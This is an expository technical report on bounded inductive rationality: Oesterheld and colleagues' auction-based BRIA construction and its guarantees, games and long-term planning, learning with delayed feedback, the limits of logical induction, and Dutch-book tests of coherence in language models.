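An agent that tested all its hypotheses equally often would spend most of its time following bad advice. To limit this, Oesterheld and colleagues use an auction in which hypotheses bid for control of each decision and lose money when they bring in less reward than they promised. The auction produces a BRIA for any list of hypotheses that a program can write out, whatever problems and rewards the agent faces.

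### How the auction works

Each hypothesis has an account of virtual money, which starts at zero. Every day, the auction goes through the same steps:

1. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for it. Its bid is its promise or its wealth, whichever is smaller.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate for the day.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward that the agent earned.
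4. Every hypothesis, whether or not it won, receives a small allowance.

A hypothesis that bids 0.9 and earns a reward of 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins the auction, so it soon can't afford high bids. A hypothesis whose rewards at least match its bids doesn't run out of money and can keep bidding.

Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to an unlimited total over time, but the total given to all hypotheses, divided by the number of days, must shrink to zero. For example, hypothesis number i could receive 1/(n × i²) on day n. The first hypothesis then gets 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and its total grows without limit, though very slowly. The allowances for all hypotheses over the first million days add up to less than 24.

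### Why the agent does not overestimate

Let A be the total allowances paid up to some day, R the total rewards, E the total of the agent's estimates and W the hypotheses' combined wealth. Money enters the accounts as allowances and rewards. It leaves only as winning bids, which are the agent's estimates. Therefore

W = A + R − E

No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so W is never negative, and

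E − R = A − W ≤ A

The left side is the agent's cumulative overestimation, which therefore never exceeds the allowances. After a million days it is below 24, an average of less than 0.000024 a day. By the second condition on allowances, this average has a limit of at most zero, as the BRIA criterion requires.

### Why a rejected hypothesis gets another test

The agent rejects a hypothesis on days when the hypothesis promises more than the agent estimates. In the auction, this happens only if the hypothesis has too little wealth to bid its full promise, because otherwise it would outbid the winner. Its wealth on such a day is therefore below 1.

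That wealth consists of all its allowances so far, plus the reward minus the bid for each day it won. So on any day of rejection,

(rewards − bids on the days it won) < 1 − (its allowances so far)

The hypothesis's record uses its promises instead of its bids. Promises are at least as high as bids, so the record up to that point is also below 1 minus the allowances. The allowances grow without limit, so if the agent keeps rejecting the hypothesis, the record must go to negative infinity, which takes infinitely many tests. A hypothesis that stopped winning would accumulate allowances until it could bid its full promise.

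### Some days of bidding

Suppose the agent chooses each day between a sure payment of 0.40 and a bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Hypothesis 1 recommends the payment and promises 0.40. Hypothesis 2 recommends the bet and promises 0.45. On day n, hypothesis 1 receives an allowance of 1/n and hypothesis 2 receives 1/(4n). If hypothesis 1 wins the tie on the first day, the auction might run as follows, with made-up digits.

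| Day | Bid of hypothesis 1 | Wealth of hypothesis 2 | Bid of hypothesis 2 | Agent's choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | payment | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | payment | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.38 | payment | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.45 | bet | 0 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.07 | payment | 0.40 |
| 18 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.41 | bet | 1 |
| 19 | 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.45 | bet | 0 |
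| 20 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.45 | bet | 1 |
| 21 | 0.40 | 1.14 | 0.45 | bet | … |

Hypothesis 2 loses nearly all its wealth on day 4 and takes until day 18 to save enough to outbid its rival. The win that day leaves it with enough wealth to survive another loss on day 19. If the digits behave like fair coin tosses, the bet is worth 0.50 on average, so hypothesis 2 gains an average of about 0.05 each time it wins the auction with its full bid. In the long run its wealth grows, and the agent bets almost every day.

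Bad luck can delay this considerably. If hypothesis 2 had also lost on day 18, it would not have won again until day 88, and a third loss then would have kept it from winning until day 434. Larger allowances shorten the wait. With an allowance of 1/(√n × i²), which also meets both conditions, a loss on day 88 would keep hypothesis 2 from winning for about 16 days instead of 346. But the allowances for the first million days would then total about 3,300 instead of 24, and bad hypotheses could waste much of that. Oesterheld told Filan that the agent learns faster if a good hypothesis gets money early, but slower if it also gives a lot of money to nonsense.

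With the smaller allowances, the agent never stops testing a hypothesis that overpromises, but the tests become extremely rare. Suppose that a third option always gives a reward of 0.10 and that hypothesis 3 promises 0.90 for it. If the best rival bid stays at 0.45, hypothesis 3 has to save more than 0.45 to win, and it loses about 0.35 each time it does. In the first million days it wins only four times, around days 33, 760, 17,700 and 410,000.

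### Running time

The list of hypotheses may be infinite, so the agent can't run all of them every day. But a hypothesis with no money can't make a positive bid, so the agent can give hypothesis i no money until day i + 1, or much later, and ignore it until then.

Suppose each hypothesis takes at most a constant times g(t) steps on day t, where the constant can differ between hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the agent then needs a number of steps proportional to g(t) × q(t), where q can grow as slowly as one likes. After running the hypotheses, the agent only has to find the highest bid and update the accounts. A logical inductor built with LIA has the much harder task of searching for prices at which all the traders' orders nearly balance.

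A slowly growing q keeps the overhead low, but it also means that few hypotheses take part. For example, if the agent had admitted only log₂ log₂ t hypotheses by day t, it would be considering about four after a million days.

Some overhead is unavoidable, by a diagonal argument like the one about snow. If a BRIA could run within the time limit for its hypotheses, one of them could run a copy of the agent, recommend an option the agent was not going to take, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis on every day with at least two options and an estimate below 1, but could never test it. If there were infinitely many such days, the agent would not cover the hypothesis, so it would not be a BRIA.

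### Guaranteed payoffs

Suppose that each day one option guarantees a reward of at least L if the agent takes it, where L may change from day to day, and that an efficient program can identify this option and calculate L. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA's average reward is then, in the limit, at least the average of L. As with the sure payment in the π example, this is because a hypothesis that recommends the option and promises L never overstates the reward, so the agent can reject it only finitely often.

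The condition about efficient programs matters when the problem is a calculation. Suppose that on day t the agent sees a network of t points and earns a reward of 1 for correctly saying whether any three of them are all joined to one another. A program can check every group of three, and there are 161,700 groups on day 100. If the hypotheses are allowed enough computing time for this, the agent's average reward approaches 1. If they aren't, the theorem ensures only the reward that some faster program can guarantee.

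The theorem also protects the agent from schemes to extract its money. If the agent can always guarantee itself a payoff of L, then its long-run average payoff is at least L, although it may still accept some bad offers.

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a small, visible prize behind. If the predictor is always right, taking only the closed box always brings the large prize, so by the theorem a BRIA learns to do this. Oesterheld and colleagues note that BRIAs generally agree here with evidential decision theory, which judges an option by the reward one should expect on learning that one has chosen it. Causal decision theorists would take both boxes, since the choice can't change what is already in them, and they could regard the result as a reason to reject the BRIA criterion. The criterion doesn't define what the agent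 would have earned by choosing differently, so it can't be used to answer them in causal terms.

### Random and pseudorandom lotteries

A lottery may pay less than its mean on any given day. But if the draws are independent and an efficient program can identify the lottery and calculate its mean, a BRIA earns at least that mean on average in the limit, with probability 1. The proof uses hypotheses that promise slightly less than the mean, like those that promised just under 1/2 for a digit of π. By the law of large numbers, their records would rise if the agent kept testing them, so the agent can't reject them forever.

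When choosing between several such lotteries, the agent therefore learns to take the one with the highest mean on almost all days, except where the difference in means is negligible. For example, it learns to prefer a 60 per cent chance of 1 to a sure 0.5. This agrees with expected utility theory, but here it follows from the criterion rather than being assumed. The theorem treats rewards as utilities, so if a person would rather have half a million dollars for certain than a 60 per cent chance of a million, the rewards have to reflect that preference.

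The digits of π are not random, so they need a different condition. Oesterheld and colleagues require that no program within the agent's time limit can choose in advance an infinite set of days on which the long-run average payoff differs from the average mean. The digits would fail this condition if such a program could pick out days on which the digit was usually 0. If the payoffs satisfy the condition and the means are efficiently computable, the agent again earns at least the average mean.

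Mathematicians generally consider this definition of randomness quite weak, because a sequence can satisfy it and still contain patterns that stricter definitions forbid. That is an advantage here, since the theorem applies to more sequences. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a version for lotteries that pay 0 or 1, which applies when no gambler with limited computing time can turn a fixed sum into unlimited wealth by betting on the payoffs at even odds. A BRIA then earns at least 1/2 on average. Nobody has proved that the digits of π meet either condition, although they seem to.

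### Choosing a probability as a decision

Filan suggested that a theory of good decisions should also give good beliefs. Each day, the agent could choose the highest price it would pay for a ticket worth $1 if some statement is true, and this price would be its probability for the statement. Oesterheld replied that this works in theory but gives weaker guarantees than logical induction. Even for fair coin tosses, the fraction of days on which a BRIA named 50 cents would approach 1, but its price would never converge because it would name every available price, including the full dollar, infinitely often.

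A logical inductor's price for any one sentence converges. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their criterion would imply the coherence properties of logical inductors. They also conjecture that adding random or pseudorandom choices to a logical inductor could produce a BRIA.

### The objection that the limit is too far away

All these results concern averages over an infinite future, so they offer little help to someone with one important decision to make. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that their theory can't determine the odds at which to bet on Goldbach's conjecture today, and they argue that no theory could. They think we can ask at most that a limited agent facing a series of problems learns to handle them well.

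The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues had proposed a more demanding standard, called bounded optimality. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program from a given set, such as those that a particular machine can run, would do better. The standard applies from the agent's first decision, but it leaves the designer to find the best program, which is usually very hard. The auction, by contrast, gives a general recipe for building a BRIA. The recipe seems useful mainly for long series of low-stakes decisions, where the agent can make the mistakes it needs to learn from without much harm.

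The auction guarantees that the limit on overestimation holds on every day, and that whenever the agent rejects a hypothesis, that hypothesis's record so far is below 1 minus the allowances it has received. The criterion itself sets no deadlines, so two BRIAs for the same hypotheses can learn at very different speeds.

### Two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma

In a game, each agent's reward depends on another agent that may also be learning. Suppose that two BRIAs play a Prisoner's Dilemma every day, with the following rewards (player 1's reward is listed first).

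| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 defects | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Defecting earns more that day whatever the other player does. The only Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice, is for both to defect. A player's maximin is the highest reward it can guarantee with a fixed choice. Here it is 0.2, because a defector gets at least that much.

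Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, named after similar results for repeated games. First, each BRIA's average reward is at least its maximin in the limit, which follows from the result on guaranteed payoffs. Second, for any pattern of play that gives both players more than their maximin, there are two BRIAs whose long-run behaviour comes as close to that pattern as one likes.

The two agents can get close to mutual cooperation if both estimate 0.5 every day and use a shared random draw to decide which days are for testing. On 90 per cent of days, both cooperate and test nothing. The other 10 per cent are test days, divided equally between the two agents and their two possible moves. On a test day, one agent makes the move assigned to that day and tests every hypothesis that recommends that move and promises more than 0.5, while the other agent defects.

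A hypothesis under test earns 0 if it recommends cooperating and 0.2 if it recommends defecting. It promised more than 0.5, so it loses at least 0.3 each time, and its record falls without limit. Each agent averages 0.6 on ordinary days and 0.35 on test days, or 0.575 overall, which is above its estimate of 0.5. Both agents therefore satisfy the criterion. Making test days rarer brings them closer to permanent cooperation.

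A BRIA aims only at today's reward, and it cooperates here because the hypothesis "defect and get 1" has failed every test. In ordinary folk theorems, by contrast, players cooperate because defecting today would bring punishment later.

The tests are unrepresentative, though, because the other agent defects on exactly the days when the first agent tests defection. The BRIA criterion allows this because it doesn't require test days to resemble other days. In the lottery results, the agent could not choose unrepresentative days because it could not predict the payoffs. Here the shared draw determines both whether the first agent tests defection and what the other agent does.

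The same method can produce very different outcomes.

| Pattern of play | Player 1's average | Player 2's average | Can two BRIAs come close to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes |
| The players take turns defecting while the other cooperates | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Both cooperate on 70% of days, and only player 1 defects on the rest | 0.72 | 0.42 | Yes |
| Both defect on 99% of days and cooperate on the rest | 0.204 | 0.204 | Yes |
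| Player 1 always defects and player 2 always cooperates | 1 | 0 | No |

The theorem therefore predicts very little about how two given agents will behave. It shows that the criterion allows cooperation, but the criterion also allows near-permanent defection. Learners that minimise regret are more predictable and end up defecting, because whenever both players cooperate, each could have earned 0.4 more by defecting.

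Cooperation has a more natural basis when the two agents are exact copies. They always make the same move, so each earns 0.2 by defecting and 0.6 by cooperating. A hypothesis that promises 0.6 for cooperating earns that amount, while one that promises 1 for defecting loses 0.8 whenever it wins the auction with its full bid. Copies therefore learn to cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

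Even this can break down, as Oesterheld explained to Filan. If a hypothesis can base its recommendation on something the other agent's hypotheses don't share, such as a private random number or a pixel in its view of a wall, it can defect on days when the other agent cooperates. It could then promise 0.9 for defecting and deliver it, so the agent could not keep rejecting the hypothesis. Once the other agent learns to do the same, both agents lose the benefits of cooperation.

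Oesterheld said that different versions of the paper reach different results, and that under some assumptions BRIAs play a Nash equilibrium. In his experiments the agents generally learned to defect, though he cautioned that their hypotheses were fairly simple and did not try to coordinate with the other agent's. The criterion would allow an auction in which hypotheses could ask for tests on particular days, which might help them coordinate. In 2023 he was still unsure whether cooperation could arise without carefully matching the two auctions. It therefore seems unsafe to expect two separately built BRIAs to cooperate.

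### Plans that take more than one day

A BRIA ignores how its current choice affects later problems, which rules out most kinds of planning. If a task comes in separate episodes, such as ten moves followed by a reward, the agent can get around this by treating a complete strategy for all ten moves as a single option and making one decision per episode.

For a task that never restarts, Oesterheld suggested to Filan that hypotheses could promise discounted rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it arrives today, 0.9 tomorrow and 0.81 the day after. The winner of an auction would receive its payment gradually as the rewards arrived. Oesterheld had not analysed this in detail, but thought it would probably work, with complications.

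A hypothesis that proposes a long plan has to win the auction at every step until the plan is finished. Suppose a plan needs 20 more steps, and each step carries a 2 per cent chance that a bad hypothesis outbids it and ruins the plan. The chance of finishing is 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent, so an accurate hypothesis can promise only about two thirds of the plan's full value. A worse plan that needs fewer steps may therefore win.

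*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* mentions auctions for combinations of items as a possible way to optimise across decisions. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, an online post based on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, explores a similar idea, in which a bidder buys control of a series of actions for a single sum. Problems arise when another bidder later offers a higher price for the remaining actions. If the owner can refuse to sell, a bidder that starts out rich can buy long series of actions cheaply and use the income to keep competitors out. Requiring the owner to sell creates a different problem.

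Suppose that the best action on day 1 leads to a coin toss on day 2 and a reward on day 3, which is 15 for heads and 5 for tails. (The post does not limit rewards to between 0 and 1.) The action is worth 10 on average, so a sensible bidder would pay up to 10 for it. But after the toss, a second bidder, the hyena, can offer slightly more than 10 if the coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. The first bidder then gets about 10 for heads and 5 for tails, an average of 7.5. It would lose on average by bidding more than 7.5, so an alternative action worth 8 would win the auction on day 1, although it is worse for the agent.

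The first bidder could protect itself by setting different prices for heads and tails in advance. The post's objection is that bidders would then have to keep track of many details that don't affect the expected value of their plans. The post also discusses using a separate prediction market to supply this information, but if the market were too closely tied to the agent's choices, it might again fail to learn about actions that nobody takes.

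Competition might also help. If several bidders wanted the contract after the coin landed heads, they would push the price towards 15, and the first bidder would again receive close to 10 on average. *Economy of Minds*, a project on groups of AI agents, uses a related payment rule in which agents bid for the right to act and each winner pays the agent that acted before it. An agent can therefore earn money from an early move that makes later ones more valuable. According to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the market such as the auction. This suggests that auctions can help coordinate several steps in practice, but it does not extend the guarantees for BRIAs to long-term plans.

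## Delayed feedback, running time and slow convergence

A BRIA receives its reward on the day it makes each choice. A reasoner who assigns a probability to a mathematical statement may wait much longer to find out how accurate that probability was, and any number of other questions can come up in the meantime. Such delays make it harder to learn from a track record and are one reason a logical inductor can be very slow to form good beliefs.

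### Regret when answers arrive late

The usual regret bounds assume that the learner sees each loss before making its next forecast. In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) studied learners whose feedback can be delayed without limit. They had in mind a learner that sees the results of small computations and has to predict the results of much larger ones. To give every question a well-defined correct probability, they replaced the computations with coin tosses.

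In the main example, a forecaster predicts the first coin once, the second coin 10 times, the third 100 times, and so on. It sees how each coin landed only after making all its predictions about that coin. The loss for each prediction is the squared error. The coins are fair, so the best possible forecast is always 0.5, which loses 0.25 each time.

We now add two gamblers, one always certain of heads and the other always certain of tails. The table shows the total losses for one possible sequence of coin flips.

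| Coin | Predictions so far | Always 0.5 | Certain of heads | Certain of tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: tails | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 2: tails | 11 | 2.75 | 11 | 0 |
| 3: tails | 111 | 27.75 | 111 | 0 |
| 4: heads | 1,111 | 277.75 | 111 | 1,000 |
| 5: tails | 11,111 | 2,777.75 | 10,111 | 1,000 |

Each new coin accounts for at least nine tenths of all the predictions so far. The gambler who called it correctly has therefore lost at most 0.1 per prediction on average, whatever happened before. Every forecaster's expected loss is at least 0.25 per prediction, so its expected average regret is at least 0.15 after every coin. A learner that weights experts by their past losses would keep shifting its weight from one gambler to the other.

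One possible remedy is to give later predictions less weight, so that each coin matters about equally. This works here, but it fails if the kth coin has to be predicted 10^(10^k) times. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor object that choosing a different discount for each environment would amount to building in the right forecaster from the start. They also suspect that real computations could cause the same problem, for example if a large physics simulation contained many copies of one chaotic subsystem.

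### Scoring forecasters on sparse records

Their own algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters on only a few of their predictions. After counting one prediction, it ignores the others until the outcome of that one is known. It then counts the next prediction on which the two forecasters clearly disagree. EvOp scores each forecaster against every rival in this way and adds a small penalty for a late place on its list. It then copies the forecaster whose worst comparison is least bad.

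In the coin example, EvOp counts at most one prediction per coin, so the gamblers can no longer recover all their losses with one lucky toss. After 40 counted coins, the forecaster that always says 0.5 has lost 10 points, while each gambler has lost an average of about 20. The chance that a given gambler has lost 10 or fewer is about 1 in 1,000.

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor prove that if some forecaster on the list gives the true probabilities for a subsequence of the questions, EvOp's forecasts on that subsequence converge to them with probability 1. That forecaster may abstain from all other questions.

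Convergence can take an extremely long time. Forty coins require more than 10^39 predictions. If the answer to a question asked on day n arrives on day 2^n, EvOp can count predictions on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, but the next one it can count comes on a day whose number has nearly 20,000 digits. The paper bounds the time to convergence for finite lists of forecasters, but says that "to call these bounds 'weak' is an understatement".

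EvOp is also not guaranteed to match a forecaster that is good but imperfect, and it has no particular tendency towards coherence. Applying the theorem to real computations would require a definition of what looks random to forecasters with limited computing time, and Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor did not know of a satisfactory one.

The logical induction criterion excludes the gamblers by requiring that an exploiting trader's possible losses be limited. A trader that bought a share in heads at 50 cents for every prediction would have $5,000 at stake on the fifth coin and $50,000 on the sixth. Its possible losses have no limit, so it does not exploit the market, however lucky it is.

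Traders who limit their losses may have to wait for answers too. Suppose an efficient program can write out a series of theorems, one for each day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n then tends to $1, even if the proofs arrive much later. Their argument uses a trader that never holds more than one share's worth of unproved theorems. If the proof of the nth theorem arrives on day 2^n and the trader buys a full share each time, it can make only five purchases before day 2^65,536, a number with about 20,000 digits.

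### Why no deadline can cover every theorem

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any logical inductor over a theory that can describe computer programs, no program can calculate a deadline by which the inductor will recognise a theorem. Such a program would take any sentence φ and any margin ε and return a day f(φ, ε) after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem.

The proof shows that these deadlines could be used to decide which sentences are theorems. Given a sentence φ, run two searches side by side:

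1. Search for a proof of φ.
2. Search for a whole number b and a day n after f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is 1 − 1/b or less.

If φ is a theorem, the first search eventually finds a proof, and the second can never succeed because the price always meets its deadlines. If φ is not a theorem, the first search never succeeds. The limiting price of φ is then below $1, since it is zero for a refutable sentence and strictly between zero and $1 for an independent one. For a large enough b, the price eventually stays below 1 − 1/b, so the second search succeeds. One of the two searches therefore always ends, and which one ends shows whether φ is a theorem. No program can decide this for every sentence, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

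For example, suppose the inductor were guaranteed to price the twin prime conjecture within 1 cent of $1 by day 1,000,000 if the conjecture is a theorem. Anyone could then run the inductor through day 1,000,001, and a price of 98 cents on that day would show that the conjecture is not a theorem.

The proof assumes only that the prices are computable and that they approach $1 for theorems and for nothing else. Any method with these features would have the same limitation, whether or not it used traders. The result concerns all theorems at once, so it leaves open whether a narrower class could have useful deadlines.

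The earlier calculation that LIA could not leave "1+1=2" at 50 cents for more than about 49,000 days started from the date of the proof, which was day 20. We can't do the same calculation for an open conjecture, because nobody knows when it will be proved or whether it will be.

### Where the running time goes

LIA may take a very long time to calculate even the first few days of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a figure for the running time, because it depends heavily on the order in which LIA lists traders and possible prices.

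Running the traders alone takes a lot of computation. On day n, LIA runs up to n traders, each with its own polynomial time limit. A trader with a limit of n^10 steps could use 10^20 steps on day 100. LIA keeps adding traders with higher and higher limits, so no single polynomial bounds the total.

Budgeter then has to check how much each trader could lose in every plausible world. If a trader has bet on 50 unrelated sentences, there are 2^50 combinations of true and false, or about 10^15. Budgeter also has to check whether each combination is consistent with everything proved so far, which may need another search. MarketMaker's search for prices adds to the running time.

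Some of this running time is unavoidable, because no logical inductor for such a theory can run in polynomial time. If one did, an efficient trader could exploit it by running the same program to compute the day's prices in advance. The inductor must therefore do more computing than any trader it has to resist. A BRIA must also use more time than its hypotheses, but the auction keeps the difference small.

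A logical inductor can price a theorem close to $1 many days before the deductive process releases it, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because those are market days, not hours of computing. In the time LIA takes to set the prices for day 50, an ordinary program might settle many of the same sentences by calculation.

Still, a given inductor's running time on day n is a fixed computable function of n, and an efficient program can write down questions that would take far longer to answer. If the answers follow a pattern that an efficient trader can use, the inductor eventually predicts them well, even though it could not have calculated them in the time available.

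LIA also has no obvious way to focus on one question. Someone who wanted to estimate the probability of Goldbach's conjecture would have to run the whole market. Garrabrant and colleagues list this as an open problem, and speculate that another algorithm might determine when training the inductor further is worth the computing time.

### Smaller classes of traders

Admitting fewer traders could reduce the running time. For example, the market could admit only linear-time traders, whose number of steps on day n is at most proportional to n. LIA's method would still work, but the market would lack some properties of a full logical inductor.

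Suppose we have a series of pairs of sentences, where the sentences in each pair contradict each other and the nth pair takes about n² steps to write down. If a market keeps pricing both sentences in each pair at 80 cents, a polynomial-time trader can sell both and make at least 60 cents a day. A linear-time trader can't write its orders in time, so a market that only has to resist linear-time traders could make this mistake forever.

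Restricting LIA to a smaller class of traders would reduce the computation needed to run them, and the argument about copying the market's program would then rule out only inductors that run in linear time. But Budgeter would still have to check the plausible worlds, and MarketMaker would still have to search for prices, so the restriction wouldn't make LIA practical by itself.

### What a guarantee in the limit permits

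A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its prices for the first 10^100 days are replaced with $1 for every sentence, including "1+1=3", because the change affects each trader's net worth by only a limited amount. Nobody could therefore tell from a finite record of a person's or computer's mathematical beliefs whether that reasoner meets the criterion, even if the record ran until the end of the universe.

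This gap seems serious, especially because Garrabrant and colleagues criticise Gaifman's condition for constraining beliefs only in the limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues concede most of this and call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They compare it to Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out, but whose basic approach of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning. They hope that the idea of traders correcting one another's inconsistencies will similarly inspire practical methods, and that designers can justify approximations by relating them to an algorithm known to work in principle.

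LIA is computable, unlike Solomonoff induction. But Solomonoff induction has a numerical limit on its errors that applies from the first bit. The logical induction criterion sets no such limit, and LIA's cap on a trader's profits is usually too high to help.

Part of the objection also cannot be met, because no method of this kind can have a computable deadline for every theorem. A guarantee without a known deadline can still be informative. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) discusses Gold's model of learning, in which a learner sees more and more of a sequence and keeps guessing which program produces it. The learner succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on a correct program, even if it doesn't know when they have. Even by this lenient standard, no computable learner succeeds on every computable sequence of bits.

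The logical induction criterion helps show what a limited reasoner can learn in principle. To judge an actual reasoner, we would need finite bounds for particular kinds of question. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how an inductor's running time trades off against its speed of convergence.

### Measuring real forecasters by arbitrage

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an efficient logical inductor, or one with useful finite-time bounds, although the search for this report was limited and may have missed one. Researchers have instead started looking for Dutch books against the probabilities that language models give. These tests apply to a finite set of answers, so they don't rely on guarantees that hold only in the limit.

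*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures incoherence as the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation. A bettor who sells half a share in each collects 60 cents and pays out 50 cents whichever is true, so the measure is at least 0.10. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) only records whether a Dutch book exists, because a bettor could increase the profit without limit by raising the stakes. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses arbitrage both to measure the inconsistency of forecasts and to correct them.

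*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) draws explicitly on logical induction. Its traders are much more limited than polynomial-time traders, since each can bet on at most k logically related claims. For a fixed k, a computer can check all such bets in polynomial time, whereas checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

The first experiment tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 600 small groups of related claims. Dragonevskiy had planned to end the project if the median guaranteed profit was below 5 cents per dollar for every model, and the highest median was 2.4 cents. A later analysis found larger inconsistencies when the same claim appeared as a yes/no question in Russian and a true/false question in English. Betting on these differences earned an average of 15 cents per dollar against the smallest model and 6.4 cents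 against the largest.

Dragonevskiy then trained the smallest model with a penalty equal to the best trader's profit. Half of the runs collapsed. In some, the model gave every claim a probability of about 0.5, and in others it gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but unrelated to the truth. A trader who uses only logic can't exploit either kind of answer. A second experiment added a calibration penalty, based on the Brier score, for claims whose truth was known. The table gives averages over ten runs, with profits per dollar staked.

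| Training | Profit from negations | Profit across formats | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | $0.282 | $0.116 | 83.2% |
| Facts and calibration penalty | $0.118 | $0.137 | not given |
| Facts, calibration penalty and trader | $0.0015 | $0.041 | 84.8% |

The trader seems to have caused the improvement across formats, while the calibration penalty accounts for part of the improvement on negations. The evidence is thin, since this is a single-author preprint without peer review and most of the test claims came from the same templates as the training claims. With the same settings, one of four runs on the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed. Before training, that model had also looked almost perfectly coherent, partly because it gave most claims a probability close to 0 or 1, with or without good reason.

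These experiments test coherence at a single moment. The trader's profits depend on logical relations that the experimenter built into the claims, and no proofs arrive later to settle open bets. In a logical inductor, such proofs make it costly to price every theorem at 50 cents forever. Dragonevskiy's model needed a separate calibration penalty to prevent the same kind of failure.
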